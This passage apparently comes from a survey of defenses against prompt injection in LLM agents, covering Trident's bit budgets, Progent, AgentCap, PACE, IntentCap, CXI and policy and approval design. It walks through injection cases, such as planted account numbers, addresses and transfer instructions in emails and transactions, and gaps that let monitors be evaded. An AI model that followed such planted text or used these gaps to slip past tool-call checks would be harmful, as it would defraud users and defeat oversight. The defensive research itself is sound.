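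An administrator writes the root policy, which sets the outer limits for every task. In the example, it permits payments of up to $5,000 to the three vendors on file, and email to colleagues and those vendors' contacts. These limits are too broad for a single task, so the policy model writes a narrower ceiling that allows one payment and replies to Jane and one vendor contact. The rules can also restrict the order and number of calls. If the number weren't restricted, an attacker might split a large payment into several that are each within the $5,000 limit.

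The policy model cannot specify the vendor in advance, because only the email identifies the caterer. Trident solves this with a policy template, a rule with a blank in it. The payment template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, provided that θ comes from a vendor record on file. Before the agent opens the email, the monitor checks that every permitted value of θ would produce a payment within the ceiling. Once the agent has looked up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor fills in θ from the record without using a language model. The template expires after the payment.

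Both planted lines now fail. The false account number comes from the email instead of a vendor record, so the root policy denies the payment without asking the user. The attendee list cannot go to the address in the email because that address belongs to neither Jane nor a vendor contact on file. The payment amount is less well protected. No trusted record lists the caterer's price, so the rule accepts any figure from the email up to $5,000. The limit would be lower if the user had named a maximum.

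Trident uses trust labels to check the values in tool calls, but it counts bits for the planning model's decisions. If it used labels for decisions too, a planner that decides again after every observation would carry each untrusted label into all its later decisions, and this label creep would soon halt the task.

### Two budgets measured in bits

Before a task starts, the administrator sets two budgets. One, the influence budget β, limits how much the planning model can learn from answers about untrusted data.

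| Question to the data model | What the planning model sees | Charge to β, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The answer | 1 |
| Which of *k* categories | The category | log₂ *k* |
| Which of *n* items, or none | The item's position, or none | log₂(*n* + 1) |
| How many, from 0 to *N* | The number | log₂(*N* + 1) |
| Extract a value or write a text | A sealed handle | 0 |

The amount the monitor counts toward the limit depends on how many answers are possible, not on which one the data model gives. The monitor also counts details such as the length of a list, because an attacker might use them to convey information.

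The feedback budget, σ, limits how much the planning model can learn about hidden data from whether actions succeed or fail. An attacker who can make a question fail, or cause the monitor to refuse a call, can send the planning model a signal without writing anything it will read. The monitor therefore deducts one bit for each success-or-failure signal that hidden data might affect. It deducts nothing for opening Jane's email, because permission to open it does not depend on its contents and the text remains sealed. If too little of the budget remains for a signal, the monitor refuses the action before running it and returns a fixed notice.

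For the caterer's email, the planning model sends the data model a single form with four fields. The first is whether the email contains an invoice, which counts as 1 bit, and the second is which of the three vendors sent it, which counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The other two, the amount and a draft reply, come back sealed and count as 0 bits. The planning model later proposes the payment and receives a result showing whether it went through, which counts as 1 bit of σ.

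Budgets that covered exactly these three signals would be β = 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.58 and σ = 1. Together they allow

2^(β+σ) = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12

combinations of signals. The planning model can respond differently to each combination, so the attacker can choose among at most 12 courses of action.

### The theorem and its assumptions

*Trident* proves this limit for any budgets. An observable trace is the record of what the planning model proposed, how the monitor replied, which calls ran and how the run ended. It includes tool names and any values the planning model wrote itself, but sealed handles appear only by name. When only the untrusted content varies, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different traces, rounded down to a whole number. The user's request and responses, the policies, the tools and the models' random choices all stay fixed. The limit holds even if the attacker changes the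 content during the run in response to what the agent does.

The proof treats a run as a tree. Each branching point is a signal that the monitor charges for, with one branch for each possible value. If a signal has *d* possible values and costs *c* bits, the charging rule guarantees that *d* ≤ 2^*c*. Suppose *r* bits remain before the signal. Each branch then has *r* − *c* bits left and, working backward from the ends of the tree, can lead to at most 2^(*r*−*c*) endings. The branching point therefore leads to at most

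*d* × 2^(*r*−*c*) ≤ 2^*c* × 2^(*r*−*c*) = 2^*r*

endings. At the start, *r* is β + σ. CaMeL-NOVA also relies on a tree of possible observations, but its planner has to write every branch in advance. Trident's planner works out only the branch it is on.

If both budgets are zero, every attacker input leads to the same trace, much as untrusted data cannot affect the steps of an f-secure plan. The bound holds even if the models behave badly, since the data model may return any answer the format allows. By a second theorem, every call the agent carries out must pass the root policy, even if the user approved it, so the 12 traces in the example contain only calls that the administrator's rules permit.

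The theorems depend on several assumptions about the surrounding system:

- Every tool call goes through the monitor, and the planning model has no other source of information, such as how long a hidden step took.
- Each tool correctly declares what data it reads and changes, and the software carries this information forward. If a search looks through the text of emails, for example, that text can influence which email it returns.
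- The root policy stays fixed, and the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Tool calls run one at a time, and every call the monitor permits succeeds.

The last assumption is hard to meet because websites time out and payments fail. If an attacker could cause such a failure, the planning model might receive information the monitor had not counted. For the bound to hold, an implementation would have to convert failures into ordinary replies that the monitor counts. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, but they cover a formal model of the monitor. The designers also verified selected parts of the actual program, but the rest is still unverified.

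The bound often exceeds the number of traces an attacker can produce. In the caterer example, the form itself might fail, which requires another bit of σ and raises the bound from 12 to 24. *Trident* sets the budgets at β = 3 and σ = 2, giving a bound of 32, but counts only 10 traces. The total is 10 if a failed form ends the task (one trace), an email without an invoice leads to no payment (three traces, one for each vendor), and an invoice leads to a payment that succeeds or fails (six traces).

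For longer tasks, the bound soon becomes very large. In one worked example, the agent compares two suppliers' offers and pays for the cheapest that can arrive on time. The monitor counts 10.8 bits against β and 4 against σ, and budgets of that size would permit about 28,500 traces. Of the bits counted against β, 6 are for the number of records in the payment tool's reply. In Trident's own tests, the median run on data-dependent tasks used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model, and 24 bits already allow almost 17 million traces. With budgets this large, the policies probably do more than the bound to keep the user safe.

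### What the bits leave out

The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how harmful they are. An attacker who makes the data model report a nonexistent invoice uses one bit, and the agent may then pay a vendor who is owed nothing. The theorem permits this branch steering because the payment is within the rules, so a dishonest vendor already on file could profit from it.

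Sealed values do not count toward either budget. If the amount is in a handle, a run that pays the caterer $500 has the same trace as one that pays $5,000. The same is true of two runs that send Jane different messages. An attacker who controls the email can therefore change the amount or the wording without using any bits, and only the rules for each tool call restrict the result. The $5,000 cap limits the payment, but no comparable rule ensures that a message is true.

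Some attacks also depend on how the user responds when Trident asks about a call that passes the root policy but falls outside the task's rules. When an email determines the agent's actions, the attacker's request may look to the user like one more item on the caterer's list. The theorem treats the user's answers as fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who persuades the user to approve something harmful.

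Both theorems concern integrity, not confidentiality. Trident's labels record whether a value is trusted but not who may read it. FIDES's labels do record who may read a value, but FIDES sets no limit on how much information reaches the planner over a whole task. An agent can also reveal private information without including it in a message, as when accepting an invitation shows the sender that the user is free at that time. *Trident* proposes measuring such disclosures in bits too, with a separate budget for each recipient, but leaves this to later work.

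## Authorizing each tool call with a capability

Limiting what the planner reads makes an agent less useful or requires careful tracking of every answer it receives. Another group of designs keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which one model reads everything and can propose any tool call, but adds conventional software that decides whether to allow each call. Planted text can still change which calls the model proposes, so the protection depends on how well the software's rules separate calls the user wants from calls an attacker wants.

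### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a simple language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value on a list or match text against a pattern. For the Bob task, one rule might be:

```
allow send_email when { to == "bob@example.com" }
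```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent applies the forbidding rules for that tool first and then the allowing ones. If no rule covers the call, Progent blocks it. It can then end the run, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal. By default it returns the message, which gives an agent that tried to follow a planted instruction a chance to go back to the user's task.

Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users can instead run it as a proxy without changing the agent, by redirecting the agent's connections to its model and tool servers. The proxy cannot check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never pass through it.

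On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Developers' rules allowed harmless read-only tools, and a language model wrote the remaining rules for each task and could loosen them during the run. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every request to loosen the rules. Narisetty and colleagues also found a large reduction in attack success in an independent test of Progent on a small open model.

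Progent checks an argument's value but not where the value came from. If Bob's address appears only in the meeting notes, nobody can write the rule above in advance. A broader rule might allow any address at Bob's company, but an attacker could then substitute another address at that company. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a bank agent must pay Apple but doesn't know the account number at first. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, Progent narrows the rule to that account. The same approach would not protect Bob's document, because outsiders can edit the notes.

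### AgentCap and the signed token

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) adds a check on where arguments came from and turns each permission into a capability token. A wrapper around the agent's tools sends every proposed call to a policy engine, along with the agent's declared purpose, such as paying a bill. If the engine approves, it issues a digitally signed token. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

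The token names the agent, its session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose. It also records when it was issued, when it expires, how many calls it covers and what the agent's trust score was. The remaining entries are an identifier, the permissions the agent had to hold first, the groups of permissions it may not combine, and a reference to the log entry for the decision.

In AgentCap's sample policy for a bank, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and allows one call. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a plumber's bill and types the account number. The agent checks the balance, which requires a separate token, and reads the recent transactions. One of them is a small payment from an attacker, with a description that instructs the agent to transfer money to a different account. If the agent proposes both the bill payment and the transfer, the policy engine checks each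 against seven conditions in order.

| Condition for issuing a token | The plumber's payment | The attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not sandboxed | passes | passes |
| The policy's catalog includes the tool | passes | passes |
| Sensitive arguments have support from a trusted source | passes, because the user typed the account number | fails, because the number appears only in a transaction description |
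| The policy allows the declared purpose | passes, as "pay bill" | not reached |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | passes, with a minimum of 0.8 | not reached |
| The agent holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps | passes, with the token for checking the balance | not reached |
| The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | passes | not reached |

For the plumber's payment, the gateway verifies the token's signature and confirms that the token has not expired, been revoked or run out of calls. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and that the token's action and resource match the call. The bank tool then makes the payment. No token is issued for the attacker's payment. AgentCap logs the reason for the refusal and returns it to the agent, which can continue with the user's task.

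The third condition matters most here. The policy marks the payment's recipient as a sensitive argument, the user's request as a trusted source and transaction descriptions as untrusted. AgentCap records which values each source has supplied and rejects a sensitive argument if only untrusted sources contain it. It still accepts an account number that appears in both the request and a transaction. In the Bob task, a policy that marked the email's recipient as sensitive would block an address found only in the notes, even if the address were correct.

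The declared purpose gives less protection because the model chooses it. An agent under an attacker's influence could describe the attacker's transfer as "send payment", which the sample policy also allows.

The token does not include the account number, and the gateway compares only the action and resource. The bank therefore receives the approved number only if the wrapper submits the same arguments for approval and execution. Suresh and Gao include the wrapper among the components the attacker cannot control.

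### The trust score

Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused request counts as an anomaly, as does a completed call that the surrounding system labels anomalous. By default, each anomaly reduces the score by 30%:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

0.56 × 0.7 = 0.392

0.392 × 0.7 ≈ 0.274

The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly. After the third, its trust score is below 0.3, so AgentCap revokes all its tokens and sandboxes it. Each normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1, so trust returns slowly.

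Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the agent entered the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. The legitimate request in each trial still succeeded. But the sample payment rule is stricter and requires a score of at least 0.8. A single refusal lowers the agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. If the agent tried an attacker's planted payment first, the refusal could therefore prevent the user from paying the plumber.

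### Delegation that can only narrow authority

When an agent gives part of a task to another agent, the second agent needs some of the first one's permissions. *AIP* (2026) explains that in OAuth, the standard most online services use for granting access, only the server that issues a token can limit its scope. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, and Biscuits, a newer one, let the holder make a more restricted token without contacting the issuer, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends both for networks of agents.

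AgentCap applies the same idea. Let a parent token allow action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations. A child token with the corresponding values *a*′, *r*′, *b*′, *e*′ and *d*′ is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose a supervising agent has a token that lets it read a customer file three times in the next minute and delegate twice. The supervisor can let a worker read the file once in the next 20 seconds, but cannot let the worker read another file or change this one. The worker can delegate at most once more. Because no agent can delegate more authority than it has, no later agent can have broader authority than the first token gave.

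Each delegating agent signs the token it creates. Before a call runs, the gateway follows the chain of tokens back to the one from the policy engine and checks every signature, restriction and revocation in it. Each token is also tied to a session, so an agent working for one user cannot pass permissions to an agent working for another. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

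The formal rule compares one child with one parent, so by itself it does not prevent a supervisor with a budget of three from giving three calls to each of several workers. Similarly, unless a forbidden combination applies, a budget of one does not stop the agent from requesting another token, because none of the seven conditions for issuing a token depends on earlier payments. CapLease, the system in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), attaches the budget to the approved authorization instead of the token, so a new token does not renew the budget.

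### AgentCap's test results

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and on all the attacks in InjecAgent. They ran each combination of benchmark and model once with AgentCap and once without.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
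| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points. The checks themselves take well under a millisecond.

Three kinds of attack succeeded with GPT-4o. Some changed only the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Some used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, and others placed a false value in a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted. No attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 under the same policies, so that result partly reflects which calls the model proposed.

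Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from descriptions of the tools and the user tasks, then froze them before the test. They included nothing about particular attack texts, but they knew what users would ask for. Developers of a general assistant would not, so they would probably have to choose between looser rules and more refused tasks. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 74.9% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and Progent completed 59.6%. But a language model wrote Progent's rules during each run, so the difference may come from the rules as much as from the mechanisms. Suresh and Gao have not yet tested attacks adapted to AgentCap.

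### Tying permission to more of the call

Approving or rejecting a whole call based on the text that influenced it is often too crude. An email reply may properly quote an untrusted web page in its body, but the page should not determine the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) argues that injection becomes dangerous when untrusted content determines an argument that carries authority, such as a destination or a command. Its system, PACT, therefore applies a different rule to each argument. On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models and completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security, though still fewer than half of the tasks.

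Three other designs from 2026 also examine the details of each call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each effect the call would have. IntentCap, from *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), bases permissions on the user's task and the source of each part of the call. CXI, from *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), approves one exact action and requires separate permission for it to happen at all.

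| Design | What it ties to the call that the other designs treat more loosely |
|---|---|
| AgentCap | The agent's past behavior and the other permissions it currently holds |
| PACE | All the effects listed for the tool, including lasting ones |
| IntentCap | A single permitted source for each field |
| CXI | The exact change the call would make, and the decision to make it now |

PACE decides just before the tool runs, because reviewing a tool in advance may not settle whether it is safe. Li and colleagues describe an add-on whose code always sends an email, with written instructions telling the model what to put in the body. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, and another tells the model to include a password. The code is the same in both, so reviewing the code alone cannot distinguish them. The difference shows up in the body of the email, which the model has already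 written by the time PACE decides.

PACE derives the agent's permissions from the user's request alone, and no later text can expand them. It then breaks each proposed call into effects, recording the operation, the target and how long the effect lasts. Nine checks cover areas including authority, confidentiality, lasting changes, delegation, budget and whether the approval is still current. A second mechanism builds a graph of how data has moved during the run and looks for a path from private or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it usually has to block the call.

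On their own, these path checks are too strict. In tests on a subset of AgentDojo with Qwen-3.8-27B, they stopped every attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect checks alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. The full system completed 67.2%, because it can restore a call that the path checks blocked if the effect checks approve it. But a restored call loses the formal guarantee that nothing flows along the path, so that guarantee does not cover every call in the tests.

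Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate of the defenses tested, or tied for the lowest, in 76 of 79 comparisons. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the most successful type of attack from 100% to 8.1%. In a small adaptive test by Li and colleagues, an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defense and in none with PACE.

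IntentCap divides an agent's input into four sources: the user's request, instructions for the workflow, descriptions of the tools, and whatever the agent reads while working. Each field of a permission belongs to exactly one source. Suppose a user asks the agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply the text of the issue, but only the request may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the software finds no matching words in the request and refuses the call. It would also refuse the call if the agent had mistaken a table heading for the repository's name.

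Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted none that it should have refused. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, which supports keeping the sources separate. Because the events were recordings, the test does not measure how often attacks would succeed against a working agent.

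CXI is designed for cases where the content of a tool call can itself have powerful effects. For example, a coding agent may need to write a patch based on an error log that an attacker can edit. The log can legitimately influence the patch, so a rule banning untrusted content would prevent the task. Instead, CXI has trusted code calculate what the patch would change in the current version of the repository, including file contents, permissions and links. A validator then approves or rejects that exact change. The approval becomes invalid if the patch is edited or applied to a different version of the repository.

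A value from the log can enter a sensitive field only through a *typed release*, which allows one checked value into one field. A release for a file path cannot be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. CXI separately checks whether the call should happen, because an attacker may benefit from making the agent repeat a legitimate action. It issues a single-use permission for the complete action and uses it up before the tool runs.

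In 400 coding runs, no call went ahead without the required permissions, and the agent safely completed the task in 231. In the other runs, the agent produced output the software could not interpret (73), proposed changes without authorization (61), or made an authorized change that did not solve the task (35). An approved patch could still be harmful, because the validator could accept a subtle security flaw.

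### What a check at the tool boundary misses

A monitor between the model and its tools can read the text that enters the model and the calls that come out, but it has no record of how one led to the other. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model can turn untrusted text into a tool-call argument that looks trustworthy, through reasoning the monitor cannot observe.

Comparing values catches only direct copying. PACE also detects private data after common forms of encoding, but not after the model paraphrases it, translates it or splits it into pieces. If the agent reads a salary list and then writes a message saying that Dana earns slightly more than Lee, the message reveals private information without containing either salary.

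Untrusted text can also influence a choice without supplying any of the words. Suppose the user gives the names and account numbers of two plumbers and asks the agent to pay whichever one finished the job. A false email can make the agent pay the wrong plumber, and AgentCap would still find the account number in the user's request. Similarly, the name of a tool always comes from a trusted list, even when an attacker's text led the model to choose that tool.

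*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to reconstruct such influence from a complete log of the run, including the model's intermediate reasoning. Its system, NeuroTaint, looks for changes in wording, effects on decisions and information that returns in a later session. Because it works after the run, it can help an investigator but cannot stop a payment. It also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may omit what influenced it.

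Santos-Grueiro proposes controlling what the model can use when it writes a sensitive field. If the model's weights are available, CXI can block attention from that field's tokens to tokens from untrusted text. If the model runs on another company's servers, a separate model call writes the field, and the software gives that call only trusted information and typed releases. In effect, this brings back the isolated planner for the most sensitive parts of a tool call, while the rest of the agent can still read everything.

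### Harm from a series of permitted calls

Checking each call separately, even perfectly, may miss a harmful sequence of calls. *AGATE* (2026) calls such a sequence a compositional attack. Each step may be legitimate, and the harm depends on the order of the steps, their arguments and what the user authorized. For example, if an agent is allowed to read customer records and update an outside project tracker, an attacker can use both permissions to publish the records.

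An AgentCap policy can forbid combinations of permissions, such as permission to read sensitive data and permission to contact outsiders, so that an agent can't hold both at the same time. Before deployment, a program checks every pair of permissions. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden. It also found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because the policy required another permission for deletion but forbade an agent to hold both.

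Banning an agent from holding permission to read customer records and permission to send data at the same time may not prevent a leak. The records stay in the agent's context after its read permission expires. If an expired token no longer counts as held, the agent could wait and then request permission to send. Rules that depend on what the agent has already done avoid this problem.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write such rules in a logic language. Their system can allow network access for a weather query but forbid it after the agent has read sensitive files. It judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, and did substantially worse without the rules about combinations and about whether tools behave as described. With so few scenarios, the result mainly shows that the rules can express these cases, not that developers will anticipate the combinations that matter.

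A monitor can also require steps to happen in a certain order. *ToolFence* (2026) represents the task as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can run only when earlier steps have left the right markers. Its monitor checks the stage of the work, the evidence for the call, the call's scope and the remaining budget. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), rules can refer to the results of earlier calls, so a rule might allow a refund only if a lookup has shown that the parcel never arrived. Rules cannot refer to the results of current or later calls, so CaMeLoT is better suited to rules about what must eventually happen.

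*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) combines memory with checks on where arguments came from. In its main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The body must come from an approved function that removes private fields, and the address must come from a particular directory lookup. A failed attempt also uses up the permission, because the message may have been sent before the error occurred. This prevents duplicates, but a temporary mail failure can leave Alice without the report.

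A small omission in the rules can still allow an attack. If the rules require the body to come from the approved function but don't restrict the function's input, an attacker could have the agent run a different document through it and send the result to Alice. Adding a rule that the input must come from the report stops this attack without blocking any legitimate way of delivering the report.

Limits on how many times a permission can be used also make policies harder to change, because broadening a permission can block a task the policy was meant to allow. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the software tries the permission for B first. A developer then broadens that permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, that uses up the broadened permission, and the agent can no longer delete B because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent could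 also use both permissions on A, which the original policy did not allow.

Agenra can prove that certain policy changes preserve every previously permitted workflow. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test it, and it approved all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. An approved change is not necessarily safe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two preserves every earlier workflow, but it also lets the agent send her a second message.

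## Who sets the labels, writes the policies and approves exceptions

Isolation software enforces labels, policies and approvals without checking whether they are correct. If a developer marks the shared meeting notes as a trusted source, a check on where Bob's address came from will accept an address that an attacker put in those notes, even though the software works as designed. An administrator who writes too broad a rule, or a user who approves the wrong request, can do the same damage.

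### Labels and their defaults

Whoever connects a tool to an agent usually has to choose the labels for its results. Microsoft's documentation for FIDES describes three ways to do this. The developer can label each item a tool returns, give one label to everything it returns, or let the results inherit the labels of the tool's inputs. Inheritance suits a tool that summarizes text, but it would be wrong for one that fetches web pages, because a page written by a stranger could inherit the trusted label of an address the user typed.

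Developers will forget some labels, so the default matters. When Microsoft announced in May 2026 that unlabeled results would count as trusted and public, it asked developers whether they would prefer a stricter default. The documentation describes one, which treats results from an unlabeled tool as untrusted. A forgotten label then tends to block legitimate calls, which developers will notice, instead of letting an attack through. But the default for confidentiality is still public, so if nobody labels a tool that reads private files, the confidentiality check will let the agent post their contents.

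A strict default can block many harmless calls when a developer first adds it to an existing agent. Microsoft suggests starting with enforcement turned off and using the log to see what FIDES would have blocked.

*Trident* treats every source as untrusted unless the administrator declares otherwise, and nothing that happens during a run can change this. An administrator may trust a whole source, such as an internal directory, if no attacker can write to it. Trident also trusts some individual fields, such as the email sender recorded by the mail server.

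Even an accurate field can carry an attacker's influence, because an attacker can word an email so that a search returns it. Trident therefore treats that email's sender address as untrusted until the planner is shown which message the search selected, and this disclosure counts against the influence budget. Similarly, paying an untrusted amount makes the account's new balance untrusted, because the balance would reveal the amount.

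Defaults don't help when a user pastes hostile text into a request. If the user copies the meeting notes into the chat, AgentCap will find the attacker's address in the user's own message and accept it. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed properly specified how to assign the first label, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step. For instance, an email may contain a header from the mail server, a paragraph by a colleague and a quotation from a stranger, and someone has to decide how to label each part.

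### Three kinds of policy author

Labels record where data came from, and a policy specifies what the agent may do with it. The designs differ in who writes the policy and what that author reads before writing it.

| Author | What the author reads | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The organization's requirements, before any task | Attackers cannot influence the rules during a run | Rules for all tasks are too broad for any one task |
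| Model with trusted inputs only | The user's request, tool descriptions and other trusted information | The rules fit the task, and planted text cannot shape them | The model cannot foresee permissions that depend on untrusted content |
| Model that also reads tool results | All of the above, plus whatever the tools return | The model can add permissions as the task turns out to need them | Planted text can persuade the model to add the attacker's permissions |

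Writing rules by hand takes skill and continuing effort. The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage Willison quotes, that users must specify and maintain security policies. This worried Willison because, after two decades in application security, he still had not fully figured out Amazon's permissions system.

Hand-written rules can also leave gaps. The administrator's policy for the Slack tasks in *Trident* let any task visit a web page without approval, and one attack succeeded by asking the agent to visit one. *Trident* also tested generic policies, which allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 52.5% of tasks under attack with the generic policies and 54.2% with the hand-written ones. It asked the user 1.07 times per run with the generic policies and 0.91 times with the hand-written ones. The hand-written rules made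 little difference to the agent's usefulness in this test. Their main purpose is to refuse some calls outright, so that a user cannot approve them by mistake.

### Conseca and policies from trusted information

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like and why. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. If the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, for example, the policy might forbid deleting anything and allow the agent to send messages only from the user's account, to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line.

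The developer decides what the policy model may read. In the prototype, this included email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of files or messages. More information lets the model write tighter rules, such as limiting email to one team instead of the whole company. But outsiders sometimes choose file names and addresses, and an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction.

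Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 without any policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

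That exception shows the limit of a policy written in advance. When a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, a model that writes the policy without being allowed to read the email must either permit a wide range of actions or block some that the task needs. Conseca also checks each action without considering earlier ones, so a policy that allows the agent to send one email would also let it send any number of them.

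Trident's policy model works under the same restriction, but its templates leave blanks for details that arrive later. When the agent proposes a call that no rule covers, the call goes to the user instead of the policy model, if the administrator's policy allows it.

### Why a policy that reads tool results can be steered

Progent takes the opposite approach. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model that maintains the policy proposes permission to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model limits posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger,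 and the same model may then propose permission to forward it.

Both the useful permission and the harmful one come from text that a tool returned, and no rule about where the text came from can distinguish them. Progent therefore controls the direction of each change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. An update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

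A solver, a program for deciding logical formulas, checks this for each tool by looking for arguments that *P*′ would accept and *P* would refuse. If there are none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the updates. An update that narrows the policy can still be wrong, though it permits nothing that the earlier policy refused. For example, a false name in a tool result could limit the rule to the wrong recipient.

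As a further precaution, the model decides whether a tool call could justify an update before it sees the call's result, and reads the result only if so. Developers can also turn updates off. On AgentDojo, the policy written from the request alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%, because most of the benchmark's requests make clear which tools the agent will need.

Evidence on how easily attackers can steer the updates is mixed. Narisetty and colleagues disguised malicious actions as steps that someone had already authorized, to persuade the model to permit them. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary attacks on the same system. The disguise may have made the agent, a small model, less likely to follow the instruction. *Trident* reports much worse results for Progent on a new benchmark, ReplanInject. When the test approved every update,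 attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. Trident's designers built this benchmark around tasks that depend on untrusted content, and some of its attacks target policy updates directly. This makes it a harder test for Progent than AgentDojo, but also closer to the situation that updates are meant for.

### Finding contradictions and gaps

Solvers can also check a policy before the agent starts. In *Trident*, the software verifies that the initial rules fit within the task's ceiling and that the ceiling fits within the administrator's policy. It checks both single calls and sequences of calls, and rejects rules under which the task could never finish. If a check fails, the policy model receives a counterexample and can try again a limited number of times.

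Rules from several authors may also conflict. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, lets an organization, a developer and a user each write permanent rules, and applies them in a fixed order of priority. A later set can decide only the calls that earlier sets left open, so a rule written for one task cannot allow a call that the organization forbids.

These checks compare one set of rules with another, so they cannot establish that either reflects what people want. In Trident's Slack tests, every set of rules could be consistent while the administrator's policy allowed visits to any web page. Conseca's policies include reasons in plain language, partly so that a reviewer can compare each rule with its stated aim. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave that comparison to experts and suggest that later work might automate it.

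### What a user approves

When a system's rules neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid a call, it has to ask the user to approve either that one call or a change to the policy. In Progent, an approved expansion of the policy stays in force until a later update narrows it. A user who approves an expansion for one good reason may also permit other calls that nobody has proposed yet.

In *Trident*, each user approval covers one exact call. The software fixes all the arguments before it asks, shows each one with its label and lets the user inspect the full text of any message. If the agent proposes the same call again, the software asks again. It doesn't ask the user about calls that the administrator's policy forbids, and it automatically approves calls that the policy allows if all their inputs are trusted.

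Suppose the caterer also charges a small damage fee, but the rules allow only one payment. The user can approve just the second payment, or ask for a rule that allows further payments to the caterer until the task ends.

FIDES can prompt the user to override a blocked call, showing the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft calls these approvals coarse. Knowing that an email tool is about to run in an untrusted context does not help much if the user cannot see which source made it untrusted.

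### How often systems ask

People who are often asked for approval tend to give it without much thought. Willison describes users who end up saying "yes" to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies that fit the task to cause far fewer needless requests than fixed ones, but their prototype did not ask users anything, so they could not test this.

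*Trident* measured how many requests its users would receive, and how many of those would show the call an attacker wanted.

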